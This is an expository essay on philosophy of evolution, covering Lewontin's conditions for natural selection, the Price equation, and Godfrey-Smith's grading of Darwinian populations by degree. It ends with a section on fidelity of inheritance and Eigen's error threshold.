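# Paradigm and marginal Darwinian populations: grading selection processes by degree

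## Why a list of conditions for natural selection is not enough

Natural selection is the process by which a trait spreads through a population because the individuals that carry it leave more offspring, and those offspring inherit it. Charles Darwin described it in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and biologists still rank it among the main causes of evolutionary change. The idea is not specific to animals and plants, and people have applied it to molecules, the cells of a single body, customs, tools, and some methods engineers use to train computer programs. Whether each application is correct depends on what conditions a collection of things must meet before natural selection can act on it.

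The usual test of whether a collection can evolve by natural selection is a short list of conditions, which the collection either meets or fails to meet. Because of problems with this list, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treated the capacity to evolve by natural selection as a matter of degree in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He called any collection with this capacity a Darwinian population, and distinguished paradigm, minimal and marginal cases.

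### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited version of the list comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). First, the individuals in a population differ in body, physiology or behaviour. Second, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates. Third, parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, which Lewontin shortened to "fitness is heritable".

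For example, the plants of an annual species in a crowded meadow differ in height, which is the variation. Taller plants shade their neighbours, catch more light and set more seed, so they have higher fitness, which here means success in reproducing. Their seeds tend to grow into tall plants, which is the heredity. The next summer, a larger share of the plants have tall parents, and the average height goes up.

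Lewontin stressed how little these conditions require. He named no mechanism of inheritance, and thought that cultural inheritance would satisfy them as well as genetic inheritance. Resources need not be scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The individuals need not be alive either. He described experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube. Without an inhibitor, ordinary strands and a mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes. With one, the ordinary strands took 4.1 minutes and the mutant 2.0, a large advantage by the standards of natural selection.

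The third principle was stronger than it had to be. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that if tall individuals leave more offspring in this generation and height is heritable, average height will rise in the next, even if height then makes no difference to anyone's success. Offspring have to inherit the height. They need not inherit the advantage. Lewontin's later wording, from 1980, reflects this, and the three classical conditions are now variation, heredity of the trait that varies, and differences in reproductive success. The heredity can be weak, since offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. (Richard Dawkins wanted much more: replicators, which pass on their structure with high fidelity over many generations.)

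Lewontin wrote in 1970 that as long as his principles hold, "a population will undergo evolutionary change". According to Massimo Pigliucci in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dawkins later claimed that something like the three conditions is enough for natural selection in any system, living or not, on Earth or elsewhere. If that were right, we could settle every disputed case by checking whether it meets the conditions.

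### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows that it is not right. Give each parent in a population a number z for its trait, say height, and a number w for its fitness, meaning how many offspring it has. Write Δz for the average height of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own height. Let w̄ be the mean fitness of the parents, and Δz̄ the change in the population's mean height from one generation to the next. Then:

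w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Mean fitness times the change in the mean trait equals the covariance of fitness and trait plus the expected fitness-weighted change in the trait from parent to offspring. If the trait is height, the covariance is positive when taller individuals tend to have more offspring and negative when they tend to have fewer. Price called this the covariance form of his equation, and *The general version of Hamilton's rule* also starts from it.

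The derivation is short, and *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* goes through most of it. A parent of height z with w offspring adds w(z + Δz) to the summed height of the next generation. The average contribution per parent is therefore E(wz) + E(wΔz). Parents have w̄ offspring on average, so this quantity also equals w̄ times the mean height of the offspring. Subtracting w̄z̄ from both sides, where z̄ is the mean height of the parents, gives w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz), because E(wz) − w̄z̄ is by definition the covariance of w and z. No step makes a biological assumption, so the equation can also describe differences between non-biological collections, as *Price's equation made clear* explains.

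In a population of two plants, one has height 1 and produces one offspring, and the other has height 2 and produces two. For simplicity, each seedling has one parent. Every offspring grows 1/6 of a unit shorter than its parent. All three conditions hold because the plants differ in height, the taller one has more offspring, and the taller parent has taller offspring. The offspring have heights 5/6, 11/6 and 11/6, so their mean height is 1.5, the same as their parents'.

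The two terms of the equation cancel, so the mean does not change. The average of w times z is (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5, and the product of the averages is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, so the covariance is 0.25. The fitness-weighted change is (−1/6 − 2/6)/2, or −0.25. If the offspring had matched their parents exactly, the mean would have risen to 5/3.

Something did change in this example, since the parents' heights were 1 and 2 and no offspring has either height, but the example is easy to modify so that nothing changes. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of a later textbook by Godfrey-Smith, two large and two small individuals reproduce asexually. The large ones do better, but one of them has a small offspring, and the new generation again contains two large and two small. Robert Brandon built a similar case with twelve individuals who differ in wealth. The heritability of wealth, measured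 as the slope of the line that best predicts offspring from parents, is 0.74, yet the composition of the population stays the same.

### Variational and transformational change

The pair of plants undergoes two different changes, as the tall one outbreeds the short one and every family line shrinks. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, drew a roughly similar distinction between two kinds of historical change. In transformational change, a collection changes because each of its members changes. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory of evolution, which preceded Darwin's by half a century, described change of this kind. Each giraffe stretched its neck towards the treetops and passed on the gain, so the species acquired long necks. Stars are a less contentious example. Every star goes through the same life history, from the main sequence to red giant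 to white dwarf, and the whole ensemble evolves because each star does.

Darwin's theory is variational. Members of a population differ at the outset, and the population changes because some kinds persist while others disappear. The typical neck length in a population of giraffes can therefore change without any individual giraffe's neck changing.

The Price equation can express this contrast. If Lamarck's giraffes all have equally many calves, the covariance is zero and E(wΔz) accounts for all the change. If Darwin's giraffes have calves exactly like themselves, E(wΔz) is zero, which leaves only the covariance. The match is rough, because E(wΔz) also includes mutation and any other differences between parent and offspring that don't come from striving. Still, the equation shows that one population can undergo both kinds of change at once, sometimes in opposite directions.

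Levins and Lewontin also claimed that, as far as anyone knows, the evolution of living things is the only historical process that is variational. They considered all theories of human history transformational. This is hard to reconcile with Lewontin's own remark in 1970 that a population would evolve under cultural inheritance too. The history of the contrast may also be less tidy than they make it, although the distinction between the two kinds of change does not depend on who first drew it. The biologist Ernst Mayr told a related story, in which Darwin replaced a belief in fixed types with attention to the differences between individuals. Nicholson (2025), in *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities*, reports that historians have found surprisingly little evidence for that story.

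### Populations that do not fit the list

Godfrey-Smith accepted that some of his counterexamples depend on exact cancellation, which a defender of the three conditions could dismiss as a fluke covered by "other things being equal". He then gave one that does not depend on a fluke. Suppose height depends on a single gene with two versions, A and a. AA plants are tall, aa plants are short, and Aa plants are intermediate and set the most seed. Tall plants still tend to have tall offspring and short plants short ones. But crosses between Aa plants keep producing AA and aa, so the population settles into an equilibrium in which the mix of heights stays the same even though variation, heredity and fitness differences all persist. Lewontin had noticed this in 1970, and his early wording excludes the case because fitness is not heritable in such a population, but his 1980 wording does not exclude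 it.

Heredity can also fail in the individuals that have the most offspring. A population might have three plants of height 1 and three of height 2. Five of them have one offspring each, of the same height as the parent. The sixth, a tall one, has seven offspring, four tall and three short. Taller plants have more offspring on average, and their offspring are taller on average, yet the next generation has six tall and six short plants, so the mean height is unchanged. The obvious remedy is to give more weight to the heredity of parents with many offspring. Godfrey-Smith thought this reasonable, but it makes the measure of heredity depend on fitness, and the two were supposed to be separate ingredients.

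The cases so far meet the conditions but produce no change. Selection can also occur when one of the conditions, a difference in fitness, appears not to be met. Two types of cell reproduce by splitting in two. Type A splits after one day and type B after two, because A has a more efficient metabolism. Every cell has exactly two offspring, so counting offspring per individual shows no difference in fitness. Counting grand-offspring does not help either, since every cell eventually has four. Yet A multiplies by 2 each day and B only by the square root of 2, about 1.41. After ten days, one A cell has become 1,024 and one B cell has become 32.

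This is a particular problem for Lewontin, because the bacteria in his surplus-broth example differed in just this way. His 1970 principles included the word "rates", which might cover the case, but his 1980 version is based on offspring counts and so excludes it. Godfrey-Smith considered rewriting the condition in terms of growth rates, but the simple growth-rate calculation assumes asexual reproduction and fixed schedules of survival and fertility. In a sexual population, tall parents do not have only tall offspring, and a type's own schedule no longer determines how fast it grows.

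The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed to rebuild the conditions on the Price equation itself. He preferred a different arrangement of it, which *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* also uses:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the average trait of a parent's offspring, and w is now relative fitness, a parent's number of offspring divided by the population mean. For Okasha, the fundamental requirement is that fitness covaries with the offspring's trait. Lewontin's list is meant to ensure this by requiring that fitness covaries with the parent's trait and that the parent's trait covaries with the offspring's. But covariance is not transitive, so both conditions can hold even when fitness does not covary with the offspring's trait.

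Godfrey-Smith found the analysis illuminating but rejected the repair. If all the parents have the same height, but some happen to leave more offspring than others and those offspring happen to be taller, Okasha's covariance is positive. Yet selection cannot have acted on height, because the parents did not differ in height.

Chance events can also satisfy the classical conditions. If height is heritable and lightning happens to kill mostly short plants, taller plants leave more seed and the mean height rises. Biologists call this drift and distinguish it from selection. The Price equation cannot draw that distinction because it records how many offspring each parent had, but not why. Godfrey-Smith therefore required that differences in the trait partly cause the differences in reproduction. This verbal requirement separates selection from drift in a way the existing algebra does not, though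 he granted that a sharper account of "cause" would be welcome.

### Generality against transparency

One could keep patching the list, but each patch would make it longer. Godfrey-Smith thought the difficulty arose because people wanted the list to be both a summary that covers every genuine case of evolution by natural selection and a recipe, a set of ingredients from which change visibly follows. His 2009 book repeats this diagnosis and calls the second aim "describing a causally transparent mechanism" (quoted in O'Connor 2012, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*).

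The two aims conflict. The most transparent recipe is the replicator dynamics model, in which two types reproduce asexually and all at once, the parents then die, offspring are exact copies, and no individuals enter or leave. If type A makes up a fraction p of the population, and the two types average W_A and W_B offspring, A's fraction in the next generation is pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B). For example, if the types start in equal numbers and each A has two offspring while each B has one, A goes from a half to two thirds of the population. Change is certain whenever both types are present and their averages differ, but almost no real population meets the model's assumptions.

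The biologist John Endler's definition instead lists mating ability, fertility, fecundity and survivorship without combining them into one measure. It therefore fits many more cases, but it doesn't imply much about what will happen, because an advantage in mating may offset a disadvantage in survival. Godfrey-Smith found it surprising that none of the writers he examined acknowledged making this trade-off between breadth and predictive power.

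He replaced the single statement with two, a summary and a recipe. The summary describes evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. It covers the fast-splitting cells, but it does not guarantee that change will follow from the ingredients. The recipe does guarantee change, but only for populations with discrete generations, where the trait covaries with the number of offspring and is part of the reason that number differs, and where inheritance has no directional bias.

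On this view a recipe is a model. It is literally true of some simple populations and of imagined ones, and it applies to others to the extent that they resemble these. Basil is close to the model because all the plants of one year die before the next year's grow. Humans are further from it because births happen all the time, and nobody can say where one generation of the whole population stops. Since resemblance comes in degrees, Godfrey-Smith saw no point in drawing a sharp border. For example, if a disease kills more of one type than another and the survivors have not yet reproduced, this counts as selection under Endler's wording but not under Lewontin's of 1980. Godfrey-Smith called it an empty question how small a fragment of the process can be and still deserve the name "selection".

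The 2009 book turns this attitude into a method. As O'Connor describes it, the book places a population in a space with several dimensions instead of classifying it as having or lacking the three ingredients. The dimensions measure how far the population has those ingredients and some further properties that affect what selection can produce in it.

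## Minimal, paradigm and marginal Darwinian populations

Godfrey-Smith kept the three classical conditions but also placed populations in a space where they differ by degree along further dimensions. The three conditions define minimal Darwinian populations, and the further dimensions distinguish paradigm populations, a smaller class within the minimal one.

### The three classes

Godfrey-Smith calls the members of a Darwinian population "Darwinian individuals". They are often organisms, but Ingo Brigandt notes in his review of the 2009 book that they may also be genes, cells or groups of organisms.

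A minimal Darwinian population meets the classical conditions of variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. A paradigm Darwinian population is a minimal one that can also produce new and complex adaptations, because it scores high on the further dimensions. Many minimal populations are not paradigm ones. A marginal Darwinian population only approximates the minimal conditions, so it belongs to neither class. Nakao's 2010 review sets out this nesting and gives a population that changes by drift as an example of a marginal one, since the differences between its members are not the reason some of them leave more offspring.

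This scheme has no name for a population that meets the minimal conditions but scores too low to be a paradigm case, which may be why writers often call such populations "marginal" too. In *Homunculi Rule*, for example, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2011) uses the cells of the human body to illustrate movement towards "a more marginal position". He also describes these cells as a Darwinian population in their own right, so in the strict sense they are minimal.

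In *Darwinian Spaces*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2011) offers the cells of a worker ant as a clear case of a population that is only minimally Darwinian. The cells interact and divide, and daughter cells resemble the cells they came from. Mutations that occur as the body grows make the cells differ genetically, and some of these mutations affect how well a cell reproduces. All three conditions hold, but selection among the cells can have very little lasting effect, because a worker usually has no offspring and even a cell lineage that outgrows all the others dies with her.

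A population can change class. Sterelny imagines a lineage of wolves whose packs gradually become more integrated and begin to resemble the packs they descend from. The population of packs might be marginal at first, then minimal, and finally paradigm. It could also change in the opposite direction, which Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinization.

### The five dimensions

| Dimension | What it measures | What happens when it is very low |
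|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity of inheritance | How reliably offspring resemble their parents | Some parents do better, but the next generation barely reflects it |
| V, abundance of variation | How much members differ from one another | No type can outbreed another, because there is only one |
| α, reproductive competition | How far one member's success reduces that of the others | A lineage can grow without displacing any other |
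| C, continuity | How far small changes in character make small changes in fitness | Slight alterations have erratic effects, and gradual improvement stalls |
| S, intrinsic dependence | How far differences in success are due to intrinsic differences between members | Luck and location decide who reproduces |

David Queller's *A gene's eye view of Darwinian populations* (2011) describes each dimension as running from 0 to 1. Paradigm populations score close to 1 on all five, although fidelity can be too high, since perfect copying would produce nothing new. Godfrey-Smith called the list "obviously incomplete". Richard Burian counts at least eight dimensions in Godfrey-Smith's book, because it adds three more for reproduction.

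The book's main diagram shows three of the five dimensions as a cube with axes for H, S and C. Paradigm populations are at (1, 1, 1). In Nakao's reproduction of the diagram, drift is at (1, 0, 0), with faithful inheritance and nothing else, and the cells of a human body are at (1, 0, 1), because a cell's prospects depend more on its location in the body than on its own characteristics. Godfrey-Smith asks readers to assume that everything in the diagram scores high on the dimensions it leaves out. Without this assumption, a population of identical clones could score high on all three axes and still not evolve until a mutation appeared.

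The scores are rough. When critics press him on how to measure them, Godfrey-Smith retreats from numbers to "high, intermediate, and low values", and then perhaps to only high and low. O'Connor doubts that this helps, because a single score, however coarse, may hide differences that matter. For example, plants in one meadow might differ greatly in height but not in flowering date, while those in another differ moderately in both. Averaging the two traits could give both meadows the same V, but only the plants in the second could evolve to flower earlier.

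V also conflates the variation a population has now with the variation it can still generate. Sterelny describes V as the supply of variation, but the two can differ. Queller treats each variable site in the genome, usually a single letter of DNA, as having its own population, made up of the copies at that site in all the organisms of a species. If every copy is the same, V is at its lowest, and it rises when a mutation produces a second version. Once all four letters of DNA are present, no new versions are possible, so V is close to zero as a measure of future variation even though existing variation is high.

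### What competition adds

α measures how far an increase in one member's reproductive success reduces the success of the others. At 1, every place that one member's offspring take in the next generation is a place lost to someone else's offspring. At 0, nobody's success costs anybody else anything.

Lewontin's example of bacteria in surplus broth shows that selection does not need a high α. Suppose 100 cells of a fast strain double every hour and 100 cells of a slow strain double every two hours. After 20 hours there are about 105 million fast cells and 102,400 slow ones. The slow strain has fallen from half the population to about a thousandth, even though it grew the whole time. Now suppose the strains keep these growth rates in a vessel that holds only 200 cells, where an overflow removes the surplus at random. The same proportions would leave a fifth of a slow cell on average, so the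 slow strain has probably gone extinct.

α also helps to say what a population is in the first place. Sterelny's example is the possums of Canberra. Some live on Black Mountain and some on Mount Ainslie, with a stretch of city in between, and possums from the two hills meet only occasionally. It is hard to say whether this is one population or two. With α, the answer can be a matter of degree, because competition is strong within each hill and weak between them.

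Queller reads α slightly differently, as replaceability. If your lineage could never displace mine, we do not belong to the same population. He uses this for genes that occasionally copy themselves to another part of the genome. A copy that jumps no longer competes with the versions at its old site, so it has migrated to a different population. The two readings may give different answers for the possums, because competition between the hills can be weak at any given time even when replaceability over many generations is considerable. A litter born on Black Mountain today takes nothing from the possums on Mount Ainslie, but if a few animals cross the city each decade, their descendants could eventually replace the possums there.

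### Who belongs to a population

Sterelny thinks α is only a placeholder, because it misses how competition is arranged. In a large forest, a tree competes with its neighbours for light, and they compete with theirs, but it has no noticeable effect on a tree a kilometre away. Suppose there are 1,000 trees and each competes strongly with six others. Then only about 0.6% of all possible pairs compete. An average over every pair would make this forest look like a population in which everyone competes very weakly with everyone, even though an advantage in the forest would have to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

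Stencel (2016), in *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, uses such chains to argue against treating a population as a property of a group. If A affects the reproduction of B, B that of C, and C that of D, A and D may still be unconnected. Stencel instead starts from a single reproducer and includes in its population everything that affects its survival and reproduction. Each tree then has its own population, which overlaps with those of its neighbours. α becomes the extent to which the success of the others in that population reduces the success of the reproducer at its centre.

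Stencel accepts that populations can contain several species, because other species affect an organism's reproduction. On this view, a cat's population includes rival cats and the bacteria in its own gut, but not the bacteria in another cat's gut. The population changes during the cat's life as its gut bacteria change. In one of Stencel's imaginary cases, chimpanzees and cats both depend on a limited supply of bananas, so each animal's success reduces that of the others, whatever their species.

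This handles the forest well, but it creates two difficulties. First, the Price equation needs one set of parents with one mean height, and the replicator dynamics model needs one proportion of each type. If every tree is the centre of a different population, the forest has no single value for either. Second, a scale of competition from 0 to 1 cannot represent helpful bacteria, whose success can increase the cat's.

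In *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, Matthewson (2015) develops Godfrey-Smith's claim that competition is a core attribute of populations that can undergo paradigmatic natural selection. He agrees with Godfrey-Smith that other attributes matter too, and he supplies a missing element by adapting the geneticist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability. He then compares his account with accounts of biological populations by Roberta Millstein and Jacob Stegenga.

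The banana case suggests why competition might need to be supplemented with exchangeability. A cat that takes a chimpanzee's food still cannot replace the chimpanzee as a parent of chimpanzees, so the two compete strongly without being exchangeable, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. Queller used "exchangeability" as a gloss on α itself, whereas Matthewson makes it an addition to competition. Separating exchangeability from competition seems right, given the cats and chimpanzees.

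### Origin and distribution explanations

Godfrey-Smith singles out paradigm populations because natural selection can explain two different things. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants as given and explains why some are common and others rare. An origin explanation explains how a population came to contain individuals of a certain kind at all. Distribution explanations apply to any minimal population in which one type is spreading. Godfrey-Smith ties paradigm status to origin explanations, because his paradigm populations are those that can produce new and complex adaptations.

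Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can explain the origin of new variants, even though mutation produces them, because selection can change a population so that a particular variant becomes more likely to arise. Suppose an adaptation needs two mutations, and the second occurs once in a million births. If only one member of a population of a million carries the first mutation, and it has one offspring, the chance that the combination appears in the next generation is one in a million. If the first mutation is useful and spreads to everyone, the combination will appear about once per generation. Selection has then made the combination about a million times more likely without causing either mutation.

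Most of the dimensions have an obvious role in this process. Offspring must inherit the first mutation (H), it must be useful before the second arrives (C), and its carriers must succeed because of it rather than through luck (S). Mutation must also keep supplying variation (V). The role of α is less obvious, because the unlimited broth had about 105 million fast cells in which a further mutation could occur, while the crowded vessel had at most 200. The comparison is artificial, since real broth runs out, but it suggests that competition matters more for displacing rivals and marking off populations than for producing novelty.

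Queller takes the target to be adaptive evolution, meaning selection that leads to complex traits that appear designed, and thinks this is the right focus. Bourrat (2015), in *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection*, likewise separates the process of natural selection from its possible products, among them complex adaptation. If we keep the two apart, selection among a worker ant's cells is as genuine as any other selection, though it produces very little.

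Inheritance at Queller's DNA sites is extremely faithful, but the population at a single site cannot explain how a new gene originates. Godfrey-Smith points out in his reply that once all four letters are present at a site, no new kind of individual can arise there, and the letters can only become more or less common. To explain the origin of a gene that codes for a new protein, we would have to combine the histories of many sites, each with its own population.

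Sterelny objects that some impressive adaptations do not belong to any paradigm population. Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. Evolution produced this elaborate partnership, but the trees and ants reproduce separately rather than as pairs, and a young tree may well acquire ants unrelated to those of its parent. Sterelny argues that if the paradigm class is meant to identify where novelty and complexity come from, it identifies only some of the sources.

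In response, Godfrey-Smith divided origin explanations into direct and co-evolutionary ones. In a direct explanation, a single population changes until new kinds of individual appear in it. In a co-evolutionary explanation, two or more populations change, each forming part of the others' environment, and their members combine into something new. The ants and acacias need a co-evolutionary explanation. He adds that one ant species effectively sterilises its tree by removing nearly all of its buds except those at the swollen thorns. This is easier to understand if the ants and the trees are separate populations than if selection acts on the pair as a unit.

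I find nothing evasive in this reply, but it does weaken the link between class and product.

The acacia partnership is new and complex, but no single population's scores would have predicted it. A high position in the space indicates what a population can produce on its own, but is little help in predicting what two populations can produce together.

### Why the space gives only a partial order

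The space can rank some pairs of populations as more or less Darwinian, but not all of them. If one population scores at least as high as another on every dimension, and higher on at least one, it is more Darwinian by any reasonable standard (leaving aside the problem of too much fidelity). But suppose one population has more faithful inheritance (an H of 0.9 against 0.5), the other has a smoother fitness landscape (a C of 0.8 against 0.4), and they match on everything else. Which is more Darwinian then depends on how much weight each dimension is given.

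If H counts twice as much as C, the weighted averages are about 0.73 and 0.60, so the first population ranks higher. If C counts twice as much, they are about 0.57 and 0.70, and the second ranks higher. Averaging may be the wrong method, since a smooth landscape cannot make up for a lack of heredity. Multiplying the scores accounts for this and gives 0.36 and 0.40, but the space does not settle that choice either. None of the book's reviewers proposes a set of weights.

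Mathematicians call this kind of ordering partial because it ranks only some pairs. Most pairs could easily be unranked. If the five scores were random and independent, one of two populations would lead on all five in only 2 × (1/2)⁵ of cases, or one in 16. With eight dimensions, it would be one in 128. Real scores are probably correlated, so these figures are only a guide, but adding dimensions to describe populations more accurately will tend to make them harder to rank.

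Claims about how a single population changes over time are often safer. Dennett says that the cells of our bodies compete less than their single-celled ancestors did, and that their success depends less on their intrinsic properties. If they have not become more Darwinian on some other dimension, they have become less Darwinian overall, however the dimensions are weighted.

### Dennett's case for degrees

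Dennett welcomed the space because he thinks essentialism, the search for the exact conditions that make a thing what it is, was a mistake that Darwin exposed. Philosophers since Socrates have wanted definitions without exceptions, and Dennett thinks evolutionary theorists did the same when they looked for the necessary and sufficient conditions of natural selection. He wants them to be Darwinian about Darwinism, a phrase he credits to Glenn Adelson. Therapsids, the animals between early reptiles and mammals, were as real as either group. Similarly, he thinks whether viruses are alive matters less than which Darwinian features they share with bacteria, aspen groves and us.

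The analogy is suggestive but does not prove much. Therapsids are intermediate because reptiles changed into mammals by small steps. Kinds of selection process need not be related by descent, so a sharp border could have separated those that count from those that do not. The cases themselves, such as the possums and the wolf packs, are a better argument for degrees, because any border there looks arbitrary. Nakao still wants a border, and complains that arranging possible cases of reproduction in a space does not establish which of them are reproduction, and that the question gets little attention in the book. Sterelny counts this as a merit because it avoids hair-splitting over whether a wolf pack has passed some threshold.

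Dennett also thinks the space lacks two dimensions. One runs from differential replication, where some things are copied more than others, to differential persistence, where some last longer. He hopes this dimension will help us understand the origin of life, before anything could copy itself well. The other runs from material to formal replication. A dividing cell passes its matter to its daughters, whereas a prion, a misfolded protein, passes on only its shape by inducing other proteins to adopt it.

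To test Godfrey-Smith on formal replication, Dennett invented a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A computer shuffles the sequences as sexual reproduction would, a laboratory builds the resulting DNA, and it goes into a human egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the baby, Hal, is their offspring. Dennett claimed that this makes inheritance a transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith disagreed, because a computer can help do something that normally happens in another way. What matters to him is that structure in the parents leads to similar structure in the child.

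Both of Dennett's dimensions describe real differences, but neither end of the formal-material one is obviously more Darwinian. Retroviruses are among the book's examples of formal reproduction, and Godfrey-Smith counts one of them, HIV, as a paradigm evolver. A population at the formal end can apparently produce new adaptations as well as any other. Persistence is different, because Godfrey-Smith thinks it has a weaker link to novelty than reproduction does. Dennett replies that Godfrey-Smith gives no grounds for this.

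## Fidelity of inheritance

H, the fidelity of inheritance, is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. Lewontin thought natural selection requires very little fidelity, while Dawkins thought it requires a great deal, which led to a long dispute over whether selection needs replicators. The dispute is difficult partly because "resemble" can mean at least three things: that copying is accurate, that taller parents tend to have taller offspring, or that a type lasts for many generations. A population can score high on one of these and low on another.

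### Copying accuracy, heritability and persistence

Copying accuracy is the chance that a given part of the parent, such as one letter of its DNA, appears unchanged in the offspring.

Heritability is a property of a trait in a whole population. It is the slope of the line that best predicts offspring from parents. If the slope for height is 1, a parent who is a centimetre taller than another has offspring who are, on average, a centimetre taller. If it is 0, the parents' heights don't help predict the offspring's.

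Persistence is how long a type survives down a line of descent. If each copy has a 99% chance of being exact, the chance that 100 copies in a row are exact is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

A trait can be reliably inherited and still have low heritability. People reliably inherit ten fingers, but many of those with fewer lost them in accidents and have children with ten, so the heritability of finger number is low. Heritability can also be high when offspring don't match their parents. In the earlier Price equation example with two plants, every offspring was 1/6 of a unit shorter than its parent, yet the slope of offspring height on parent height was 1.

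The slope also doesn't show why offspring resemble their parents. People inherit religious beliefs and sometimes fortunes from their parents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heredity and Heritability* notes. Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?*, imagines individuals with no inborn differences who live along a gradient of resources. Those at the rich end grow taller, and offspring settle near their parents, so tall parents have tall offspring. Biologists also define heritability as the share of the variation in a trait that comes from additive genetic differences. On that definition, heritability in Bourrat's example is zero.

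Godfrey-Smith's phrase "fidelity of heredity" could refer to heritability, accuracy or persistence. Heritability determines whether a population responds to selection at all. Accuracy and persistence have more to do with whether it can retain the resulting changes.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders predict how much a trait's average will change from one generation to the next by multiplying the trait's heritability by how far the selected parents' average exceeds the population's. If the heritability of height is 0.5 and the selected parents are on average 4 units taller than the population, their offspring will be on average 2 units taller than the population was. The other 2 units are lost because half of the parents' advantage came from things they did not pass on, such as better soil.

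With a heritability of only 0.05, the same selection gives a response of 0.2 units. Ten generations would still add 2 units if the heritability and the strength of selection stayed the same. This is why the heredity condition for a minimal Darwinian population can be so weak.

The rule fails when inheritance has a directional bias. In the two-plant example the heritability is 1, and the parents' average height, weighted by their number of offspring, is 1/6 above the plain average. The rule therefore predicts that average height will rise by 1/6, but it stays the same.

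### The error threshold

Shifting the average value of a trait is a modest achievement compared with evolving a complex organ such as an eye. According to Sterelny, a large, undirected change to an organism is almost certain to do harm, while a small one has a reasonable chance of helping, so complexity has to accumulate in small steps. Each step has to be copied accurately enough to persist while later ones are added. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how accurate the copying must be.

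Suppose a favoured sequence makes up a fraction p of a population and leaves σ copies for every copy a rival leaves. It has L sites, and copying goes wrong at each site with probability μ. A copy is exact only if all the sites are right, which has probability (1 − μ)^L. Faulty copies join the rivals, and we can ignore the tiny chance that a rival mutates back. In the next generation the favoured sequence makes up the fraction

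p′ = pσ(1 − μ)^L / (pσ + 1 − p)

The denominator is never below 1, because σ is greater than 1. So if σ(1 − μ)^L is less than 1, the favoured sequence shrinks as a share of the population in every generation until it is gone. It persists only if

σ(1 − μ)^L > 1

Taking logarithms gives L < ln σ / −ln(1 − μ). For small μ, −ln(1 − μ) is approximately μ, so L must stay below about ln σ / μ. If the favoured sequence has a twofold advantage and the error rate is one in a thousand, the limit is 0.693/0.001, or about 693 sites.

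When the sequence does persist, its share settles where p′ = p, at (σ(1 − μ)^L − 1)/(σ − 1). With σ = 2 and μ = 0.001, this gives:

| Length in sites | Copies that are exact | Final share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 81% |
| 500 | 61% | 21% |
| 690 | 50.1% | 0.3% |
| 700 | 49.6% | 0 |

A larger advantage raises the limit only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of σ. Raising σ from 2 to 20 moves the limit from 693 sites to about 3,000, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth moves it to about 6,930. In a 1966 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, the biologist George Williams similarly defined a gene as hereditary information under a selection bias several or many times greater than its rate of change.

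Dennett uses the term "error catastrophe" for the case in which mistakes in transmission undo adaptations faster than new ones can accumulate, and notes that the earliest replicating systems had to avoid it somehow. It is hard to see how they did, because accurate copying takes complex machinery, the instructions for that machinery are long, and a population can't maintain long instructions until its copying is accurate. Sterelny attributes the "brutally difficult chicken and egg problem" of life's origin to this need for machinery.

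The threshold also shows that a sequence can be copied with high accuracy at each site and still not persist. At 1,000 sites with the same error rate, a copy has one mistake on average and matches its parent at 99.9% of sites. But only 37% of copies are exact, and twice 0.37 is less than 1, so the favoured sequence disappears.

A population past Eigen's error threshold may still be adapting. Eigen's calculation, in this simple form, assumes one favoured sequence and treats every departure from it as equally bad. If each mistake reduced fitness only slightly, a population could hold steady at, say, 990 correct sites out of 1,000, even though no particular sequence lasted. The threshold limits the persistence of exact types, and how much that matters for adaptation depends on how smooth the fitness landscape is.

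### Why perfect copying stops evolution

Even if errors are harmful, an H of exactly 1 can leave a population without the variation that selection needs. Suppose one individual in an asexual population of 1,000 belongs to a type that leaves twice as many offspring as the rest, and every copy is exact. After 20 generations its type makes up about 99.9% of the population. Soon afterwards the other types are gone, and if the environment then changes, selection has no alternatives to act on.

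Sex delays the point at which selection runs out of variation, because it can combine variants from different individuals even when each gene is copied perfectly. If ten sites each have two versions, shuffling can produce 1,024 combinations. Selection can work through these, but no others can arise without new mutations.

The useful range of fidelity lies below 1, though perhaps only slightly. In a sequence of 100 sites, an error rate of zero produces no new variants. At 0.01 per site, about 37% of copies have exactly one mistake, the small kind of change most likely to help. At 0.1, the average copy has ten mistakes and only about 3 in 10,000 have just one. But if the current best sequence has a twofold advantage, the population will lose it at any error rate above about 0.0069. So the best rate is between zero and 0.0069, and its exact value depends on how often a mistake is an improvement.

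### Whether selection needs replicators

A replicator, as Dawkins defined it in 1976, scores high on accuracy and persistence. *Ideas are Not Replicators but Minds Are* (Gabora, 2004) lists Dawkins's three requirements: a replicator lasts long enough to replicate, at least one version of it makes many copies, and the copies are still almost identical to the original after several generations. Organisms that reproduce sexually fail the third requirement. Dawkins compared them to clouds, which form and disperse, while genes persist through their copies.

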